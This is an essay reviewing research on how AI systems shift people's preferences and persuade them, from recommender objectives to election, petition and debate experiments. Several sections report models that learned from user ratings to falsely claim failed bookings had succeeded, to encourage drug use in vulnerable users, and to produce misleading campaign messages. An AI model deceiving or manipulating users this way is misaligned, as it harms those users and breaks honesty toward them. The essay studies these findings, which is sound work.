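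In the paper's own example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because he doesn't want it. It makes him a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure scores 100. The total is zero after two exposures, so influencing Bob gives a net gain from the third, as it does with Leo.

Most people would call that manipulation, but we can't tell that from the numbers alone. If we replace the clips with violin lessons, which Leo finds worthless on the first day and loves afterwards, the same table describes a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem sometimes isn't enough to determine the right objective.

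### Would a shorter horizon help?

If the app is trained on one day at a time, Leo gets his books. A short horizon removes some incentives to change what people want. If a change takes ten steps, a system trained on five can't learn to make it. And when influence lowers reward at first, a short horizon may end before the gains arrive.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result for the opposite case, where the horizon is long. It applies to people with two possible reward functions and a predictable, one-way change between them. Suppose the system scores each step by the person's reward function at that moment, and can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without it. Then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon will change the person. Leo meets the condition, since the averages are 1 after the change and 0.6 without it.

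Short horizons create problems too. Clickbait gets more attention today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system rewarded only for today's attention will always choose clickbait, while one also rewarded for attention over the following weeks may learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No single horizon is safe, because some harmful influence increases reward only in the long run and some only in the short run.

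A system's real time horizon can also be hard to determine. A developer might train an app on same-day ratings, but release several versions each month and keep the one with the highest monthly total. She would then be selecting for slow effects that the training ignored.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. The table below applies each one to three days with Leo, assuming that without the app he would find his own books, worth 0.5 a day to him, and keep loving them.

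| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Result for Leo | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Leo's on each day | Clips | It pays to change him if the later gains are large enough |
| Final reward | Leo's at the end, for all three days | Clips | Whatever he wanted before the change counts for nothing |
| Initial reward | Leo's at the start, for all three days | Books | He may stay stuck with early preferences, or end up in a life he dislikes |
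| Natural shifts reward | That of Leo as he would have been without the app | Books | The app can't help him develop further, and can still influence him badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leo's on each day, but the app must leave his preferences to develop as they would have without it | Books | There may be almost nothing the app is allowed to do |
| Myopic reward | Leo's today, ignoring every later day | Books | Clickbait still pays, and the app can't plan |
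| Privileged reward | That of whichever Leo the designer declares to be right | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose, and the app may still move him away from the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Leo he could become | Books allowed, three days of clips ruled out | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Final reward does the least to stop the app from changing what people want. Even over a single day, Leo would rate clips 1 after watching them, while a book would have earned 0.6. Carroll and colleagues say final reward resembles standard RLHF, in which raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Under final reward, the assistant that persuaded all nine residents to want 100 would get a perfect score. Recommender systems that train on clicks are closer to real-time reward.

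Initial reward keeps Leo reading, just as counting Resident 50's earlier preferences would have kept the hall's budget at 50. But it does so only because Leo preferred books when the app started, and most of us would want to protect that preference. If an earlier app had already made him love clips, this one would keep showing him clips even after he drifted back to books, and so make him prefer clips again.

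Serving a person's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial ambition urges him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every step at −10. Natural shifts reward, which uses the preferences he would have had without the system, has the same problem, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

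The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. The designer chooses a policy that passes this test and that no other policy beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. A violin teacher whose pupil hates the early lessons would also fail, even if the pupil were later grateful.

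The model assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. The assumption that there is an "inaction" to compare with is more of a problem, since it is hard to say what someone would want today if they had never used a recommender system. The reward functions also score only what happens, so Leo has no direct way to say that he would rather not become a person who loves clips. Other researchers use causal diagrams to find incentives to change preferences, or penalise systems for the shifts they cause.

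### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn manipulation from user ratings. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

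In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users described wishes such as returning to drugs, and the model learned to encourage those wishes. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Larger Gemma-2 models developed them too.

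Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers had only some users reward it. These users had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

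Safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved test scores but barely reduced the harm. In the booking setting, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

This is good evidence of a learned incentive, because the safety-trained model behaved well almost all the time until training on ratings changed it. It is weaker evidence that a model would learn to change what people want. Mostly the model learned to approve of wishes that users already had, or to hide its own failures. The setting most like Leo's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly,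 so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

The experiments involved no real people, and the model had only one or two turns in each conversation. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow influence over weeks. On the lack of real participants, the researchers reply that the behaviour could emerge even if only a small minority of a provider's real users rated this way.

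Paid raters are somewhat harder to manipulate than users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate.

### Competing for an audience

Competition gives sellers and election campaigns a further reason to train models on people's reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful.

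For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personas, who chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's written reasons. GPT-4o then flagged problem messages on 1,024 new items for each task. The table gives the share of messages flagged before and after training with the variant that used written reasons.

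| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but by less than the paper's summary might suggest. The summary's figure of 188.6% more disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Llama's rate on the same task fell. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, but Qwen gained only 2.4 points in the run that produced that rise.

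The sales gains carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The side effects depended more on the audience. With simulated people built from demographic data instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, but on average campaign disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou add that real users might notice and punish invented facts that simulated ones accept.

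Like the study of thumbs up and down, this experiment shows a learned incentive. The models became more misleading because misleading messages sometimes won, even though nobody rewarded them for misleading people and they were instructed to be truthful. El told IBM Think that without built-in constraints, optimisation may push a model's behaviour outside what is acceptable. Some constraints already exist. OpenAI's service rejected the election data when the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable block on sales or social media data. Each simulated person chose only once, so the models could not gain by changing what the audience would want next time.

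### Influence that no reward explains

A model can also influence people without any sign that it learned to. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a summary that GPT-4o wrote as a historian and teacher, with no instruction to persuade. The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

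Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers gave the summaries a liberal slant, readers averaged 3.67, and with a conservative slant they averaged 3.36. All the summaries were factually accurate, so the influence came from emphasis and framing, as it did when the assistant in the hall chose which engineer's report to show.

This is a side effect. The experiment gives no reason to think that GPT-4o had learned to move opinions, and it can't show where the slant came from. It also compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which is not a neutral baseline. The difference was small and not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The experiment covered two events, and participants answered straight after reading. But when millions of readers get the same slant, its effects don't cancel out, just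 as the default that pulled the residents' agents towards 70 didn't.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provides evidence from ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without showing the researchers the raw text. The study looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. In a check against human ratings, the models' ratings were within one step on the four-step severity scale more than 95% of the time.

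Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that organised groups were persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, and some who had sent them later said "it wasn't me".

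These ratings mostly measure what a conversation *could* do. The researchers found signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, the category closest to preference shift. The method may have missed such cases, because someone whose values have changed has little reason to complain about it in the same chat.

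The study can't show a learned incentive either, but it found a condition under which one could develop. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. Training directly on such ratings would reward these conversations. In a separate test on invented prompts, a scoring model the researchers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer. Problem cases also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't attribute this to any model, partly because the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

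### Guiding the change or following the person

Kanwal and Tran respond by dropping the assumption that people have a fixed preference to satisfy. They treat alignment as a control problem in which a system's actions change both the world and the person, and they ask the designer to govern the direction of those changes. They say changes in people's values should be coherent, hold up under the person's own reflection, rest on sound information, stay within bounds that prevent manipulation, and leave the person more capable when the future is uncertain.

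They also divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. This helps with Leo, whose rating of an evening's clips records a short-term want. He may also think of himself as a reader, but an app that learns only from daily ratings gets little information about that. Reflection is still no more reliable a test for Leo than it was for Resident 50, and a sudden love of the violin could fail the coherence test.

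*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* starts from a different problem, that models trained on averaged preferences suit hardly anyone. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their ratings will be direct with everybody. The paper cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalised models on a benchmark of user-specific tasks. It concedes that personalisation brings filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model adapts to each user within shared safety limits.

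Those limits would probably stop a model from encouraging drug use, but they might not stop the app from showing Leo clips, which are harmless in themselves. The paper proposes that models keep learning from engagement and ratings as people's preferences evolve, and it describes the main challenge as telling a stable preference from passing noise. Leo's new preference is stable, but the app caused it.

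Training on averages isn't a safe alternative, since El and Zou rewarded their models for pleasing a majority and the models still produced more misleading messages. Kanwal and Tran's conditions also require more personal knowledge than an average can give. To judge whether Leo would stand by his new taste, a system would need to know how he sees himself and what he cares about in the long run. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, personal details like these let the model pick out the 2% of users it could exploit.

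## How far do tailored AI messages change minds?

Personal details can help a model choose whom to target, but they may or may not also make its messages more convincing. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by openly trying to persuade paid participants and measuring how much their views change.

In a typical experiment, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed law. Some then talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while a control group discusses an unrelated topic with one. Everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, in percentage points.

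Most studies measure policy attitudes, meaning how strongly people support or oppose a policy. Attitudes reflect both beliefs and preferences, so a ten-point shift, like Resident 40's higher figure, doesn't show which changed. Fewer studies measure beliefs, preferences between candidates or products, or actions such as signing a petition.

### Does tailoring help?

Early results suggested that tailoring had a strong effect. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to readers' profiles persuaded better than generic ones, even when readers knew the messages were tailored. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues found that in short online debates, an AI given its opponent's demographic details persuaded people more often than human debaters did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reviews these findings alongside less favourable ones. In other research, AI-written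 political messages based on people's demographics and politics did no better than generic messages.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), the largest study, found little benefit from tailoring. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and their policy attitudes moved by around ten points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Simon reports that fitting the answers to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much".

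These studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Suppose a generic leaflet moves readers by 5 points, one that matches their personality also moves them by 5, and one that clashes with it moves them by 2. A study comparing matched with clashing leaflets would find a gain of 3 points, but a campaign that switched from generic to matched leaflets would gain nothing. One favourable result, on political advertisements, comes from comparing matched with clashing messages. Clashing messages may even backfire, as they did in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) when chatbots argued about defence spending in terms of values that the participant did not share. Comparing a tailored AI with human debaters doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either, because the AI's lead includes everything else it does better than a person.

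Studies also differ in what they count as untailored. A chatbot with no profile of a user can still tailor its arguments to what she says. If she says she opposes a new railway because of the noise, it can talk about noise. A profile adds only what she wouldn't have told it anyway. In the *Levers* study, conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Tailoring during the conversation may explain some of the gain.

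A conversation also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message, which may explain more of the difference. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each group the same facts and claims in a different style. Attitudes moved 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing view. Neither tailoring the message to the reader nor turning it into a conversation worked much better than a single generic message.

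Tailoring can also mean answering a person's own reasons. In the conspiracy theory experiment, participants named a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 replied to that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%. This effect seems to come from the facts in the replies, even though they were tailored. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers kept the content of such conversations constant and varied the framing. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect.

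### Style, circumstances and stock picks

Rahman and colleagues separated two kinds of tailoring that earlier experiments had mixed together. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings. It adapted its manner of speaking to personality for half the participants, and used demographics and values to decide what to emphasise for half. The halves overlapped, so some participants received both kinds of tailoring and some received neither. Neither kind changed the evidence or the recommendation.

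Participants noticed both kinds of tailoring, but only tailoring to their circumstances affected their rankings. With it, 59.2% revised their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking about doubled. Participants who received this tailoring said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. People who began further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct.

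All six rankings were defensible, and the best one for a given person depends on how much risk she will accept, so the outcome is closer to a preference than a belief. Tailoring could help here, since an investor near retirement may have good reason to hear more about risk. But the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the participant. The AI could have used the same profile to argue for any of the six, so tailoring made an arbitrary recommendation sound suitable. The experiment was small and covered one unfamiliar choice. People had few settled views to defend, which may be why tailoring mattered more than it did for political attitudes.

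Software may also tailor messages to things people never disclose. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted to signals from participants' bodies. People found it considerably more persuasive when they did not know about the sensing, and the advantage shrank when they did. The study covers only 96 conversations, and its clearest result is about how persuasive the chatbot seemed, which is weaker evidence than a change in attitude.

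### More facts, less accuracy

In the *Levers* study, the models that included the most facts and evidence in their answers changed attitudes the most. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* adds that models trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training. The researchers also checked nearly half a million of the models' claims and found that arguments containing more information tended to be less accurate.

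Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether true claims persuade better than false ones. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Beliefs moved substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward than people who heard the case against.

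The results favoured truth in some ways. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more very large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of the arguments for it. The models were also much worse at promoting conspiracies when instructed to state only accurate information.

### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, AI was roughly as persuasive as an ordinary person. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found no clear difference on average between AI and human persuasiveness, though results varied widely by model, topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

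Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a human or an AI tried to persuade participants of one of ten positions on British policy, in text conversations that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

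| Human persuaders | How many | Shift in policy attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed people's views, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

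The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which left it tied with the coached debaters. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

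That fits the *Levers* result, but the evidence that claims are the cause is indirect. The researchers varied length and speed, which reduced the number of claims, but a slower, shorter conversation also gives people more time to think of objections. An AI that persuades by making many claims may inform people when those claims are true, but some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

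Most of the change did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the AI's small remaining effect is hard to attribute to participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for months.

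AI can shift opinions in speech as well as in text. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice assistants that argued for a position shifted opinions by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a control group. A non-directive assistant shifted them by 0.37 points. GPT-4o's uninstructed history summaries also shifted opinions in the experiment by Shu and colleagues.

### Election experiments

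Policy attitudes may be easier to move than loyalty to a candidate. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this before three national elections, using chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates. They measured participants' preference between candidates on a 100-point scale and asked how they would vote. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In a US study of more than 2,000 people before the 2024 presidential election, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points.

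Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched the vote they said they would cast (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, Vanguard, 2025). He added that participants might not vote as they said they would. A month later, about a third of the American effect remained, which would be a little over one percentage point.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. It also describes a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue that divides the parties less than a presidential race does. A chatbot that argued for the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning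 candidates made more inaccurate ones. An account on AIhub warns that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns care about attitudes mainly because they hope people will act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) measured both attitudes and actions. In two experiments, 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom talked for about seven minutes with a model that either urged them to sign one of eight real petitions or discussed something neutral. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails.

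The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, they also had a modest effect on attitudes, raising support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.

The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation between the two effects (0.05). Of the eight persuasion strategies compared in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies, which included helping people plan exactly when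 to act and building on small commitments, raised signing by 23.7 points.

With only 15 and 8 conditions, a weak link could have gone undetected. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. The reversal for the information strategy is harder to dismiss because it appeared in a direct comparison between strategies.

Part of the explanation is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. The chatbot persuaded some people and mobilised others. In the hall, mobilising alone can move the median. If Residents 80 and 90 stay at home, the median of the other seven answers is 40. If an assistant gets them to take part, the median rises to 50, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

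AI persuasion can also increase charitable giving. In the fourth experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased giving by 6.6 pence per person over a control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Someone who gives away a small bonus or an email address may still refuse a larger request.

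### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues back

In nearly all of these experiments, participants were paid to sit through an attempt to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion that came up during people's ordinary use of a chatbot. It is the strongest evidence against expecting the laboratory effects to carry over to ordinary life.

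The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

| Kind of persuasion | Shift in policy attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question (points) |
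|---|---|---|
| Hidden, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 |
| Open, in one conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate. This is plausible, but the table alone does not establish it, because the comparison between the two groups does not measure how many people would agree to a persuasive conversation if nobody assigned them to one. If one voter in twenty agreed, the open conversations would move the electorate by about one point, the same as the hidden persuasion, but if one in two hundred agreed, they would move it by a tenth of a point.

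The experiment also can't show that hidden persuasion failed *because* it was hidden. The open conversation focused on the policy, while the secret arguments appeared only when users raised it. Since announcing the aim did little to weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs, how much the conversation dealt with the policy probably matters more than whether the AI disclosed its aim. People may rarely bring up economic policy when they ask a chatbot for recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

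### Is exposure the real limit?

Several researchers had reached a similar conclusion before the field experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate in an experiment on attitudes to immigration with 5,198 participants, then asked how many voters a campaign could reach. According to PsyPost's summary, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, they found that the difficulty of getting people to talk with political chatbots substantially limits the chatbots' impact at present. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues more broadly that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI will mostly reinforce their habits.

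People may also resent AI outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies give participants no choice about seeing the messages, and so leave aside whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. Their experiment, with 1,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, examined how people judge such outreach and the consequences of those judgements. Voters who feel tricked by a campaign's chatbot might turn against the campaign, and an experiment that measures only their views on a policy would miss this.

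Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat expert persuaders in experiments, so we should see the results in the world, and he finds none. This is a reasonable challenge to the more dramatic predictions, but its strength depends on how visible success would be. A shift of one or two points in an election is difficult to trace to any cause, and people who run hidden campaigns don't publish their results.

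The need to reach people may not be a firm limit on AI persuasion, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to win their attention first, and unlike an outside campaign, it can change what the chatbot says. If the chatbot raised each user's chance of supporting a policy by only one percentage point, that would amount to about 100,000 more supporters among ten million users.

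Some uses of AI also expose people to a topic whether or not they want a debate. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes experiments in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a slanted AI. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's slant, and moved further than when people read similar suggestions as static text. Warnings before or after the task made no difference. Although these people were taking part in a study, someone who asks AI for help with an essay on capital punishment raises the topic herself.

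*The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that AI-generated comments changed minds more often than human ones in a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. This field evidence comes from unpaid users, but they are an unusual audience because they had asked to hear opposing views. The researchers stopped the experiment after an ethical backlash, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses the comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

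In Kalla's field experiment, a hidden chatbot argued against people's existing views on one economic policy. It did not urge people who already agreed to sign, donate or vote, although the largest effects on action in the petition experiments were among supporters. It also did not try to sell anything. Shopping is a different setting because shoppers bring up the subject themselves, when they are about to act. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a real eBook with a chatbot's help, and 61.2% picked a sponsored title when the chatbot was free to promote it, far more than when sponsored titles were only displayed prominently.

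The residents of the hall, who go to the assistant to talk about the budget, are in the same position. But Kalla's chatbot only argued about a policy, while the assistant spent weeks trying to change what Resident 50 cares about. A taste for handsome halls might be harder to instil than a new opinion on a tax, or it might last longer once she has it.

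## What would show that an influence is manipulation?

How far someone's view moved can't by itself show manipulation. Resident 40 went from 40 to 60 both when the assistant hid an engineer's report and when it corrected her mistake about the roof.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the debate around four things to examine: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. They concentrate on manipulation that no designer intended, so the designers' intentions can't settle whether an influence is manipulation. Other researchers and philosophers look at whether the influenced person's reasoning went wrong, whether she accepts the influence once she knows about it, and how she would have changed without the system.

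### The incentive test

One test is whether the training set-up gives the system an incentive to change the person. Such an incentive exists when changing the person raises the reward the system receives during training.

The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what and marks the system's decision and its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws one with five boxes for a system that recommends posts. The user's original opinions shape the system's model of those opinions, and the model guides the decision about which posts to show. The score is how often the user clicks, which the posts affect both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

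The route through the user's mind creates what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision to that variable and from there to the score. The user's original opinions don't meet this condition, because they affect clicks but the system can't change them.

Suppose calm users click on 20% of posts and agitated users click on 30%, whatever the posts are about, and only political posts agitate people. A system that maximizes clicks will show political posts and get 30%. If the user saw the same posts but kept the opinions she would have had after a harmless feed, clicks would fall to 20%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the change in her opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on them.

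A designer can remove the incentive by changing the score. A separate model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the system is scored on those predictions instead of real clicks. The system then gains nothing by agitating the user. This works only if the separate model predicts what the user would click with their original preferences. If it learned from users whom earlier posts had already agitated, the incentive would return, so Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting the clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

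An investigator needs to know the whole training set-up to run this test. A diagram shows only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is. It may also be unclear which boxes to draw, since people's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

The incentive test wrongly counts good teaching as manipulation. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve results does better by changing what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. The test also misses manipulation that a model has copied. Novels and internet posts are full of guilt trips and flattery, and a model can learn these from its training text without being rewarded for influencing anyone.

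### The intent test

A system in training might by chance do something covert and harmful that raises its score. Calling that manipulation seems too strict if the system never does it again, so the intent test requires that it reliably act on its incentive. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible.

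Suppose a companion app is scored on the length of its conversations, and when a user types goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely without her. Hal Ashton, drawing on criminal law, proposed four conditions for a result to count as intended. For the app to have intended to keep her talking, it must have had another reply available, been able to observe whether she stayed, foreseen that the reply would keep her, and benefited if she stayed. An outsider can check all of these except foresight, which depends on what the model predicts internally. Researchers have looked inside a model trained only on transcripts of a board game and found that it tracked the state of the board, but a prediction about a lonely user's feelings would be harder to find.

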